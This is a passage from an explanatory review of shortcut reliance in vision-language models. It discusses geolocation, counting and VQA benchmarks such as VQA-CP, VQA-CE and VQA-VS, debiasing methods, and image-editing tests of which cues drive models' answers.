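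Wasi and colleagues call the 892.54 km figure a median in their text and a mean in their table. It must be a mean, because GPT-5-mini's figure in the same column is 1,389.79 km, and another of their tables shows that only 17.25% of its answers were more than 1,000 km off. If 1,389.79 km were the median, at least half of its answers would have been more than 1,000 km off.

The distinction matters because a few very large errors can dominate a mean. Even if GPT-5-mini's other answers were all off by 1,000 km, the worst 17.25% would have to be off by more than 3,200 km on average. Gemini's typical error is therefore probably well below 892.54 km, and its mean is high because Gemini put about a tenth of the pictures on the wrong continent.

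Some of the distances also reflect trouble with writing coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right country for 73.96% of the pictures, yet its coordinates were off by an average of 4,720 km. The smallest InternVL model had an average longitude error of 4,379 degrees, which valid coordinates could not produce because longitude runs only from −180 to 180.

Wasi and colleagues report that models often name a neighboring country, such as India for Bangladesh or Argentina for Uruguay. They attribute this to models relying on the broad look of a region and neglecting details such as license plates, road markings and the lettering on signs. The overall figures fit this pattern of neighboring countries only loosely. GPT-5-mini named the wrong country on the right continent for 17.59% of the pictures, which is more than half of the pictures whose country it got wrong. Only 2.54% of its answers named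 the wrong country but fell within 200 km of the correct location, so most of its mistakes were confusions within a broader region rather than between places close to a shared border.

Guessing the larger of two neighboring countries is also likely to be right. The published percentages imply that the benchmark has 58 pictures from India and 9 from Bangladesh, so a model that recognized the region and always answered "India" would be right for 87% of them. InternVL3-78B fits that pattern, with 72.41% right for India and 11.11% for Bangladesh. GLM-4.5V doesn't, since it got all nine pictures from Bangladesh right and 71.93% of those from India.

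### Temperate, urban and other defaults

According to Wasi and colleagues, models that are unsure of the climate or the environment answer "temperate" and "urban". These are also the most common labels in the benchmark, so a model that always gave them would score 40.0% on climate and 44.5% on environment. The best models score 73.06% and 75.21%.

The results by climate show that some models strongly favoured the answer "temperate". Kimi-VL-Thinking was right for 85.40% of the pictures from temperate places but only 2.02% (8 of 396) from continental ones. Gemma-3-27B scored 83.33% on temperate places and 15.40% on continental ones. GPT-5-mini had a much smaller gap, at 82.47% and 55.84%.

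The terms may explain part of this. The benchmark uses the Köppen–Geiger climate classification, which separates temperate from continental climates mainly by how cold the coldest month gets, and a photograph taken in July can't show that. People also call much of the continental zone temperate in ordinary English, so a model could recognize the place correctly and still choose the wrong label.

For environments, suburbs are the main problem. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 75.93% of the urban pictures but only 8.47% of the suburban ones, perhaps because it called most suburbs urban. Gemma may instead have defaulted to "rural", since it was right for 82.67% of the rural pictures but only 54.17% of the urban ones and 38.34% of the mountain ones.

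### Which cues help with place

TimeSpot labels each picture with its main cue to location. The following figures are the shares for which three models named the right country.

| Main cue to location | Pictures | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-3-27B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 355 | 79.2% | 61.4% | 38.9% |
| Road signs or language | 236 | 75.0% | 63.1% | 39.4% |
| Vehicles | 156 | 68.8% | 55.8% | 32.3% |
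| Mountains or coast | 295 | 68.1% | 51.2% | 25.4% |
| Natural vegetation and landscape | 354 | 52.3% | 39.8% | 18.1% |

All three did best with things people had built or written and worst with natural landscapes. Wasi and colleagues interpret this as a reliance on "semantic shortcuts" over physical evidence, but buildings and signs simply contain more information about a country. A road sign in Finnish almost certainly means the photo was taken in Finland, while a pine forest could be in any of a dozen countries. The human scores are not broken down by cue, so they don't show whether people have the same pattern.

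Fine-tuning gives slightly better evidence that a model can learn to recognize countries from these pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which seems to have answered "USA" for everything, went from 14.20% to 19.24% after the researchers trained it to name countries. Since the United States is already the most common country, the model couldn't have improved by switching to a different constant answer. It must have started to use the images, though it still got about four out of five wrong.

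### The best-known city in the country

A model that recognizes the country but not the city can still name the city that people mention most. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, tested for this with FairLocator, a set of 1,200 Google Street View images from 111 cities. Half of the set covers six countries, with ten images from each of ten large cities per country. The researchers removed the images' metadata and asked four models, three times per image, for the continent, country, city and street.

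Lagos accounted for a tenth of the Nigerian images, but GPT-4o answered "Lagos" 131 times out of 300 (43.7%). It never answered "Uyo" or "Nnewi", two other cities in the set. For Brazil, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" 181 times (60.3%). At most 30 of those answers could have been right, so at least 151 of its 237 wrong answers for Brazil were "São Paulo".

Because every city has the same number of images, the scores are easy to compare with a simple rule. A model that always guessed the same large city for each country would name the correct city in about a tenth of the images whose country it identified correctly.

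| Model | Right country | Right city under this rule (approx.) | Right city in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.7% | 9.1% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.2% | 8.6% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 75.4% | 7.5% | 21.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 24.8% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

LLaVA, the weakest model, did about as well as the rule predicts, and Huang and colleagues confirm that it tended to name one city for each country, such as Moscow for Russia and Mumbai for India. The other three models did much better than the rule. Even GPT-4o on Nigeria and Gemini on Brazil, the two examples above, got more than 20% of the cities right. They must have been able to tell some cities apart and named the famous one when they couldn't.

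Outside the benchmark, guessing the most photographed city would often be sensible. People post far more photographs from Lagos than from Nnewi, so "Lagos" is the best guess for a Nigerian street with no other clues. FairLocator weights all ten cities equally, which exposes the habit but also makes it look more harmful than it would be on a random sample of photographs. People in smaller cities are still worse off, because the models will keep assigning their photographs to somewhere else.

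The other half of the set covers 60 of the world's larger cities in 43 countries. On average, the four models named the right city for 48.8% of the images from wealthy cities and 41.7% of those from poorer ones. The gap by population was wider, with 52.4% for cities of more than ten million people and 38.5% for smaller ones. The paper's abstract gives larger differences of 12.5 and 17.0 points, which are roughly the biggest drops for any single model. For Gemini, the difference between wealthy and poorer cities was only 0.8 points.

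The population gap is more convincing than the wealth gap. Accuracy varies greatly from city to city, and if the standard deviation is around 25 points, comparing 20 wealthy cities with 40 poorer ones gives a standard error of about 7 points. The average wealth gap is no larger than that, while the population gap is twice as large. Wealth and size also overlap, because the researchers counted a city as developed if it was among the 50 with the most millionaires, and big cities have more millionaires.

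### Do models go by a single cue?

In one of two tests for shortcuts, Huang and colleagues collected ten images each from the Chinatowns of Bangkok, Johannesburg, Lima, London, New York and Sydney, all of which have red lanterns and Chinese lettering. If these cues led models to answer with a city in China, accuracy should have been close to zero. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 56.7% in Johannesburg to 100% in New York and Sydney, and Gemini's from 66.7% to 100%.

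This rules out the crudest shortcut, but a model could still be naming the best-known city. Each of the six cities is the largest in its country, so a model that defaulted to the largest city, for example by answering "Bangkok" when it detected a Thai sign behind the lanterns, would have scored perfectly. Chinatowns in smaller cities would be a better test.

The researchers also suspect that models associate modern streets with rich countries and rural scenes with poorer places. GPT-4o placed city scenes from Cape Town in San Diego and Nice, and Llama mistook a tidy street in Brasília for Sydney and high-rises in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, for New York. These examples suggest a shortcut worth testing, but the researchers don't report how often models made such mistakes or the opposite one. Cape Town and San Diego also have similar climates and coastlines, which could explain that confusion instead.

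Asking a model for its reasons doesn't establish which cues it used. In one example, Gemini correctly placed a street in Kano, Nigeria, after writing that the vegetation looked tropical, the architecture was possibly African, and there were no clear signs or license plates. None of that distinguishes Kano from hundreds of other cities. Huang and colleagues suspect that such answers come from prior knowledge of places rather than from the reasoning the model writes out.

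The models don't seem to have memorized the images. In three American cities, accuracy was 84.6% on street views from 2019 and 82.5% on views from 2024, which were too recent to be in the two strongest models' training data. GPT-4o was usually more accurate on the researchers' own unpublished photographs than on Street View, and its score for Shanghai rose from 36.7% to 93.3%. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models' biases may differ in size.

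### Animals with an extra leg

The mined rules for number don't show whether a model counts or remembers, because both give the same answer in ordinary photographs. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, separated the two by altering familiar things. They had an image generator draw 91 animals and add a leg to each, which produced 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also added or removed elements of car and shoe logos, flags and game boards, and removed or replaced pieces on a chessboard. People checked the images and rejected those that were poor or debatable.

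The researchers then asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) "How many legs does this animal have?" or an equivalent question, and told them to count the legs. The wording was neutral and contained no false statement. The models had answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly, but they were nearly always wrong about the altered ones.

| What changed | Images | Average accuracy |
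|---|---|---|
| One leg added to an animal | 273 | 2.12% |
| A row or column added to or removed from a game board | 84 | 2.26% |
| Parts of a car or shoe logo changed | 207 | 6.13% |
| A star or stripe added to or removed from a flag | 120 | 9.25% |
| One cell of a patterned grid changed | 168 | 22.44% |
| One chess piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, half of them altered | 396 | 50.87% |

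The image counts include three sizes of each picture. The overall average is 17.05%, or 11.4% without the optical illusions. Those questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

Altering the illusions had little effect on the models' answers. In one illusion, two identical circles look different because of the circles around them, and in the altered version they really are different. The models were right for 23.74% of the altered pictures. Half of the pictures are originals, so the overall score implies that the models were right for about 78% of those. They therefore gave the well-known answer almost as often when it was false (about 76%) as when it was true (about 78%).

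### How many errors match the remembered fact

Vo and colleagues report that 75.70% of all answers matched the usual fact, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo that had been changed to have four. The share among wrong answers is higher. Without the illusions and patterned grids, the published averages imply that about 82% of answers were the remembered number and 9% were correct, so about nine in ten wrong answers were the remembered number.

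Poor counting alone would not produce this pattern so reliably. Most of the changes were by one, so a model equally likely to count one too many or one too few would give the remembered number about half the time. But overlooking the added part would have the same effect as remembering. A model that missed the thin third leg of a bird would answer "2" even if it had never seen a bird. Accuracy was lower on car logos (0.44%) than on shoe logos (17.57%), which the researchers suggest is because the logos looked smaller on cars.

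The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't resolve this either, because a model could answer every question correctly from memory, such as how many legs a puma has, without being able to count legs.

Other results are stronger evidence that the models rely on memory. When the researchers wrote the subject's name on the image, for example "Adidas" on the altered logo, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points, although the stripes were as easy to see as before. They also trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. So the encoders' output included information about the extra leg, which was lost or overridden later. The encoders presumably came from open models, since the companies behind the five tested models don't release theirs.

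Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of remembered answers from 75.70% to 35.12%, so the surroundings evidently helped trigger the usual answer. But correct answers rose only about half as much as remembered answers fell, which means that about half of the answers that changed became wrong in some other way. The models seem to have both relied heavily on memory and counted poorly. For flags and boards, the researchers also redrew the picture in a different style, so the background was not the only thing that changed.

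The patterned grids involve no outside knowledge, because the researchers invented them. In each grid, the number of marks in every cell but one follows from the cell's position. When models miscounted the exception, 56.02% of their answers were the number that the pattern predicted. A regularity within a single picture can apparently have the same effect as one learned from the web.

### Attempts to make the models look

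Vo and colleagues also asked a yes/no question about each picture, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all the original pictures but only 25.11% of the altered ones, so they mostly answered "yes" to both. Telling them to check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference. Showing them examples of five-legged pumas didn't help, and some responded that the examples might not be valid.

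Models do better on some altered pictures. In the researchers' own comparison, GPT-4o scored 81.2% on an earlier benchmark of yes/no questions about pictures that contradict common sense, such as a cat smaller than a mouse. This is probably because those changes affect more of the picture. A tiny cat alters the whole scene, whereas a fourth stripe on a shoe leaves everything else as expected.

On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then fell with still longer reasoning. Models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest, so the decline doesn't prove that thinking too long does harm. Letting o4-mini crop and zoom in on images raised its score by only about two points, and it used these tools for less than a third of the questions.

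Larger models did slightly worse. In the Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL families, they gave the remembered answer about 1.26 times as often as smaller ones. Similarly, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model answered "10:10" more often for clocks. Models trained specifically to count did better, averaging 36.02% and giving the remembered answer less than half as often as the five main models. People working under a time limit scored roughly 45% to 96%.

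GPT-5 and Grok 4, the newest models that Vo and colleagues tested, were similarly inaccurate and biased. Both came out in 2025, so these results can't show how well models from late 2026 count an extra leg or stripe.

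## Test questions on which the usual cue gives the wrong answer

Vo and colleagues had to create new pictures to find out whether models counted or relied on memorized answers. Existing photographs can serve the same purpose if researchers select test questions for which the usual answer is wrong. A shortcut raises a model's score on an ordinary test set, which resembles the training data, but lowers it on a set of these questions.

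### VQA-CP and its changed answer frequencies

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built VQA-CP ("changing priors") by redistributing the training and validation questions of VQA v1 and v2. They grouped questions that had the same opening words (the "question type") and the same correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if the answer to both is "white". A program then assigned each whole group to training or testing, until the test set held about a third of the data. In the v1 version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in testing.

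The program was also designed to include the words needed for the test in the training set. In v2, 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training questions, and about 96% of the test answers are among the 1,000 most common training answers.

In the earlier invented example, the answer to "What time of day is it?" is "afternoon" for 50 pictures, "night" for 30 and "morning" for 20. If the 30 night pictures make up the test set, the 50 afternoon and 20 morning pictures remain for training. A model that always answers "afternoon" is right for 71% of the training pictures and none of the test pictures.

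But the sky shortcut can survive this split. A model that has learned from other questions, such as "Is it night?", to connect darkness with "night" could get all 30 test pictures right and still be unable to tell morning from afternoon. If the 20 mornings go into the test set instead, a model that relies on the sky gets all 80 training pictures right and all 20 test pictures wrong. VQA-CP breaks the link between a question's wording and its answer, but whether it also breaks a shortcut that involves the image is a matter of luck.

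Models that do use the image can also score poorly on this split. If "morning" is never the right answer to this question in training, the model learns not to give it, however well it recognizes a morning. A low score on VQA-CP therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the image.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no questions in VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 19.36% |
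| Neural model without the image | 43.01% | 15.95% | 35.09% |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 38.35% |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA challenge | 59.71% | 36.33% | 41.01% |

The first row would be zero on VQA-CP if the annotators had always agreed. The yes/no column is the most informative because random guessing would score about 50%. Even the 2016 challenge winner scored lower than that, so what it had learned about the questions led it to wrong answers.

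Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, GVQA, that identifies what is in the picture separately from what kind of answer the question needs. It scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, about 6 points above SAN, the model they built it on. On the ordinary v2 questions it scored 48.24%, about 4 points below SAN.

### Training a model to rely less on the question

Other researchers kept the existing models and changed how they trained them. Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, add a second network during training that receives the question but not the image. For every possible answer, this network produces a number between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the main model's score by it:

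masked score = score from question and image × σ(score from question alone)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training loss depends on the masked scores, so the second network affects how much the main model learns from each example.

In the paper's illustration, the question is "What color is the banana?" and the second network gives "yellow" a value of 0.8 and the other colors lower values. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. The main model learns little from this picture, since the question alone was enough to get the answer. If the banana is green, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. The mask therefore increases the green banana's loss from about three times the yellow one's to 20 times.

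A separate loss trains the second network to answer from the question alone. The researchers discard this network after training, so the main model answers without it.

RUBi raised the accuracy of the researchers' own base model on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%. All of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65%, and questions about numbers, where it rose from 12.81% to 20.28%. Accuracy stayed at 43.2% on the remaining questions, which include those about seasons and places.

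Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the biased model first, using only the question type, and then train the main model in combination with it. If *b* is the biased model's probability for an answer and *p* is the main model's, the combined probability is proportional to:

p × b^g

The main model gains little by learning what *b* already predicts. For each example, it also learns a value *g* that controls how much the biased model counts. To stop the main model from setting *g* to zero and learning the bias itself, the researchers added a penalty that favors a strong contribution from *b*. This version, LMH, scored 52.01% on VQA-CP v2, about 12 points above ordinary training. The researchers acknowledged using the test set to choose the penalty's strength.

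### High scores from random guesses

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) argued that many of these methods did well because they exploited how VQA-CP was built. Each group of questions goes entirely into either the training set or the test set, so an answer that is common for a question type in training tends to be rare in the test, and vice versa. A model can therefore raise its score by avoiding the answers it saw most often in training.

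To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that uses only the opening words of the question. It counts how often each answer followed those words in training and then guesses at random, choosing rarer answers more often. The program scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on numbers, compared with 72.78% and 31.12% for the best published methods in their comparison. It scored 0.02% on the other questions, which have too many possible answers for this approach to work.

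They also took an ordinary VQA model and used its second choice, instead of its first, as the answer to every question. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%. Swapping "yes" and "no" in the fully trained model's answers should have given only about 57%. The researchers reported each method's accuracy at the stage of training where it scored highest on the test set, so the 82.44% probably comes from an early stage, when the model was still giving the most common answer almost every time.

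Their second criticism was of this kind of selection. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so nearly everyone used the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The test was supposed to measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar answer frequencies, but researchers were tuning their models to those frequencies.

Their third criticism was of how researchers usually checked that a method had not damaged performance on ordinary questions, which was to retrain the model on VQA v2. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common answers in v2, so a method that reverses the answer frequencies does little harm there. Choosing rarer answers lowered the random program's yes/no score on v2 only from 65.55% to 64.11%. On questions held out from VQA-CP's training set, the score fell from 70.10% to 55.36%.

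Teney and colleagues recommended holding out 8,000 such questions for this check and judging methods mainly on questions whose answers are not "yes", "no" or a number. They trained a model with a method called RandImg, which teaches it to give the correct answer a low score when the question is paired with a random picture. At a moderate setting, RandImg still raised accuracy on these other questions from 43.95% to 45.99% in the test set, but accuracy fell from 55.66% to 53.40% on the held-out questions.

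A later experiment supports the criticism that models can score higher on VQA-CP by ignoring useful information. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, cut the opening words off every training question, leaving only "the flower" from "What color is the flower?" The UpDown model then scored 42.3% on VQA-CP v2, slightly more than the 41.53% after training on full questions. On VQA v2, the same change lowered its score from 65.56% to 52.65%.

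Moving the opening words to the end of the question had a larger effect, raising the score of another model, LXMERT, from 43.29% to 53.66% on VQA-CP v2 without any debiasing method. Most of the gain was again on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 29 points, compared with about 2 points on questions with other answers.

### VQA-CE: examples where every mined rule fails

The closest thing to a reply was VQA-CE ("counterexamples"), a test that needs no artificial training set. Corentin Dancette and Remi Cadene, who led the work on RUBi, built it with Damien Teney and Matthieu Cord, so both sides of the argument were involved. They mined rules, most of them multimodal, from VQA v2's training data and checked them against its validation questions. They put a question in the Counterexamples subset if every rule that applied to it gave the wrong answer, and in the Easy subset if at least one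 rule gave the right answer. This produced 63,298 counterexamples and 147,681 easy questions. No rule applied to the remaining 3,375.

In one counterexample, the question is "What sport field is in the background?" and the picture contains a racket. The mined rule predicts "tennis", but the correct answer is "soccer". UpDown and ViLBERT both answered "tennis".

| What produces the answer | All questions | Counterexamples | Easy |
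|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules, combined by voting | 42.26% | 0.00% | 61.13% |
| Neural model with only the image | 23.70% | 1.58% | 33.58% |
| Neural model with only the question | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
| SAN | 55.61% | 26.64% | 68.45% |
| UpDown | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 32.91% | 77.65% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

All four full models scored about 30 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. This drop overstates how much they relied on shortcuts, because the counterexamples include fewer "yes" and "no" answers and more unusual questions, which would be harder for any model. Human scores on the same subset would help show how much of the drop comes from harder questions. The models also can't have always followed the rules, because they would then have scored zero on the counterexamples.

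Comparing models on the same subset avoids this problem. BLOCK scored 0.37 points higher than UpDown overall but 1 point lower on the counterexamples, so its advantage came entirely from questions that a shortcut could answer. ViLBERT, which had trained on a separate set of captioned images before VQA v2, scored higher on both subsets.

The researchers then tested debiasing methods by applying them to UpDown.

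| Training method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE counterexamples | All v2 validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.74% | 33.91% | 63.52% |
| RUBi | 44.23% | 32.25% | 61.88% |
| LMH | 52.05% | 34.26% | 61.15% |
| LMH with CSS | 58.95% | 34.36% | 53.55% |
| RandImg | 55.37% | 34.41% | 63.34% |

A combination of methods that included CSS, which hides important words or objects in training examples, produced the largest gain on VQA-CP, at 19 points, but it gained less than half a point on the counterexamples and lost 10 points overall. RUBi made the model worse both on the counterexamples and overall. None of the seven methods tested gained more than half a point on the counterexamples, and the best of them was RandImg, which its inventors had presented as a simple baseline.

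This result fits how the methods work. A network that receives only the question can learn that "yellow" is the usual answer for bananas, but not that "what sport" together with a racket predicts "tennis", because the racket appears only in the image.

### Nine shortcuts at once

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to nine kinds of cue. Four use only language (the question type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, or the question type with a keyword), and two use only objects in the image. The other three combine an object with the question type, a keyword or both.

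Their benchmark, VQA-VS, leaves the natural answer frequencies in place. The researchers set aside a random quarter of the merged VQA v2 data for testing, then grouped those questions by each cue in turn. They kept the groups where a few answers dominate, as measured by normalized entropy:

normalized entropy = −Σ p(answer) × log p(answer) / log(number of different answers)

The value is 1 when all answers are equally common and 0 when there is only one answer. A group qualifies if its value is below 0.9. Within each qualifying group, the test set contains the questions whose answers occur less than 1.2 times as often as the average answer.

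Suppose that the answer to 100 questions about the time of day is "afternoon" 70 times, "night" 20 times and "morning" 10 times. The normalized entropy is 0.73, which is low enough for the benchmark to use the group. The average answer occurs 33.3 times, which puts the limit at 40, so the 30 questions answered "night" or "morning" go into the test set. With the earlier frequencies of 50, 30 and 20, the entropy would be 0.94, and the benchmark would not use the group.

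| Model | Ordinary test | Rare answers for the question type | Rare answers for the main object | Average of all nine tests | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 65.20% | 32.43% | 33.39% | 46.80% | 41.57% |
| UpDown with LMH | 56.89% | 33.36% | 33.72% | 45.85% | 52.01% |
| UpDown with SSL | 64.81% | 31.41% | 32.45% | 45.62% | 57.59% |
| LXMERT | 72.21% | 36.46% | 37.69% | 53.70% | 47.19% |

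LMH gained more than 10 points on VQA-CP but less than one on the most similar VQA-VS test, which also uses the question type. SSL, which balances the training data through an additional task, gained 16 points on VQA-CP but lost points on VQA-VS. Results also depended on how researchers chose which version of the model to report. SSL raised UpDown's average by 0.24 points if they used the VQA-VS test sets to choose, but lowered it by 1.18 if they used ordinary validation data.

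LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, beat every debiased version of UpDown on all nine tests. Its average score on them was still 18.5 points lower than its score on the ordinary test, although here too the reason may be that rare answers are harder.

In another experiment, Si and colleagues kept the number of training questions fixed and varied the share that a shortcut could answer. UpDown's accuracy on common answers improved little once that share reached 30%, but its accuracy on rare answers fell substantially as the share rose. Evidently, a model needs only a modest number of typical examples to learn the usual answer, and most additional ones take the place of examples that could have taught it the exceptions.

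VQA-VS covers fewer of the visual cues that matter for times and seasons. Its 81 object groups seem to correspond to the 80 kinds of object labeled in COCO, which include clocks but not sky, snow or trees. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the available image labels limited which visual cues they could include.

### Filtering current benchmarks

All of these tests concern models that learned to answer questions from one known dataset. Today's vision-language models train on far larger collections that are often private, so outsiders can't change the answer frequencies in training or mine the training data for rules. Researchers instead find and remove benchmark questions that a model can answer without the image.

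MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions, and MMMU-Pro both come from this kind of filtering. MMStar's developers discarded questions that language models had answered correctly without the image, then reviewed the rest by hand. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) checked how well this had worked by comparing models' results with and without the images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models as a group were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. But chance alone would produce such ties on 17.0% of the questions if the answers given without the image were unrelated to the questions. That leaves an excess of only about 48 suspect questions.

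Lucky guesses also inflate counts that pool several models' blind answers, like the 70% figure for VQA v2. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46.1%) correctly without the image. *DatBench* gives the formula for how often this would happen by guessing. If *M* models guess independently on a question with *N* options, the probability that at least one is right is:

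1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

If five models guess at random among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 76%. The set contained 2,280 multiple-choice and 536 yes/no questions. If all the multiple-choice questions had four options, at least one random guess would have been right on about 2,260 questions in the whole set, slightly more than the number that at least one model actually answered correctly. The comparison is rough because real models often make the same guess or decline to answer, but the 46.1% can't be read as the share of questions that give away their answers.

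Removing the answer options lowered scores much more than one might expect from these audits. When the DatologyAI team turned AI2D's multiple-choice questions about science diagrams into open questions, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. Guessing explains part of the drop, since a model that knew 40.53% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 55%. The remaining 22 points could come from clues in the options, but options also help a model that understands the diagram by showing it what kind of answer to give.

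*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* gives a better-controlled example of filtering. The researchers wrote filters for each type of question in VSI-Bench, the template-based video benchmark. One filter used the difference between an object's size and the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions. The researchers then tested the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on the original and filtered benchmarks, before and after training it on similar questions.

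| | Original, with video | Original, without video | Filtered, with video | Filtered, without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

Filtering widened the gap between the trained model's scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the filters had removed questions that depended less on the video. But the trained model still gained 11.7 points on the filtered set without the video, which means much of the shortcut remained.

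The gap widened markedly for only two models, the ones with the highest blind scores on the original benchmark. Filtering also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The researchers therefore present the filtered version as a separate test, not a replacement for the original.

Filtering can also lower scores simply because researchers test the same models they used to choose the questions. Those models have already failed the remaining questions, in some cases through bad luck. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), which filters questions about traffic videos, avoids this by using one model, LLaVA-OneVision, only for evaluation.

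The wording of a question designed to have an unusual answer can reveal that the usual answer is wrong. *Seeing is Believing* gives the example of asking what is unusual about the color of a rose. A model can infer from the wording that the answer is not "red", much as models could infer from the construction of VQA-CP that they should avoid common answers. The researchers class such questions as badly framed, along with those that have no clear usual answer, such as a question about the color of a dragon fruit.

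These filters mostly detect shortcuts in the text, so they can miss questions that a model answers from the sky or another single visual cue. The VQA-CE approach could address this in TimeSpot. If only the night pictures look dark, the two sky rules fail on 584 of the 1,455 photographs, all taken at sunrise, in the morning, at midday or at sunset. A model that relied only on brightness would score zero on these. But neither "afternoon" nor "night" is correct for any photograph in this subset, so a model could gain marks just by avoiding both answers, as Teney and colleagues showed for VQA-CP. Researchers would therefore also need to report the model's score on the other 871 photographs.

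## Edited images that show whether a cue caused the answer

The counterexamples in VQA-CE differ from other questions in many ways, so a low score on them can't show which cue misled a model. Editing a picture is a more direct test. If researchers change only one thing in the picture and ask the same question, any change in the model's answer must come from the edit.

Suppose that a photograph shows a station clock at 3:00 under a bright sky, and the question is "What time does the clock show?" Darkening the sky leaves the correct answer at 3:00, so a model that reads the clock should answer as before. Moving the hands to 9:00 changes the correct answer, so the model's answer should change too. A model that answers from the sky fails both tests. For any answer, the effect of a cue is:

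effect = P(answer | picture with the cue) − P(answer | same picture without the cue)

One mined rule linked aircraft to the answer "airport". Painting out the aircraft while keeping the runway would show whether the model had responded to the aircraft.

Questions about seasons are harder to test this way. If snow is the only sign of winter in a picture, removing it also removes the evidence for the correct answer, so a changed answer is not an error. An edit meant to preserve the correct answer works only if the rest of the picture still supports that answer.

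### Removing objects from photographs

Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, made both kinds of edit automatically. They took questions from VQA v2 that all ten people had answered the same way, and used a neural network to replace objects in the images with background. In one set, they removed objects that neither the question nor the answer mentioned, so the answer should have stayed the same. In the other, they removed one of the objects that the question asked the model to count, so the count should have fallen by one. To keep the images realistic, they removed only objects that covered less than 10% of the image.

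They tested CNN+LSTM, a simple network without attention; SNMN, which works through a question in steps; and SAAA, the model by Kazemi and Elqursh whose answers Manjunatha and colleagues had mined for rules.

| | CNN+LSTM | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original pictures | 60.21% | 70.26% | 66.04% |
| Answer changed after removal of an irrelevant object | 17.89% | 7.85% | 6.52% |
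| Of which right to wrong | 7.44% | 3.47% | 2.85% |
| Of which wrong to right | 6.93% | 2.79% | 2.55% |
| Answer did not fall by one after removal of a counted object | 81.41% | 78.44% | 78.92% |

Some of the changed answers seem to come from shortcuts. When the researchers removed the ball from a soccer field, all three models switched their answer to "tennis", although the field and the players were still there. Removing a bowl from another picture let models recognize the room as a kitchen, which suggests they had associated the bowl with bathrooms.

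Average accuracy would not have shown most of these changes. The simplest model changed its answer for almost 18% of the edited pictures, but its accuracy fell by only about half a point because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the changes from wrong to right are especially revealing. The models choose from 3,000 answers, so a random change would almost never land on the correct one. They put the chance at 0.013% for the simplest model, but observed 6.93%. However, when a model is uncertain, two or three plausible answers usually have similar scores, and on a yes/no question any change from a wrong answer is likely to be a correction. Slight disturbances from the editing could therefore cause many of these changes even if the model had never relied on the removed object. Removing objects that covered less than 1% of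 the image turned about 7% of the simplest model's answers from right to wrong, compared with 8.7% for objects that covered 9–10%. This weak dependence on size is consistent with the model's top answers often being nearly tied.

Faulty edits can't explain much of the inconsistency. Three people checked 4,960 edited pictures for which at least one model had changed its answer, and all three agreed that the original answer was still correct for 91% of them.

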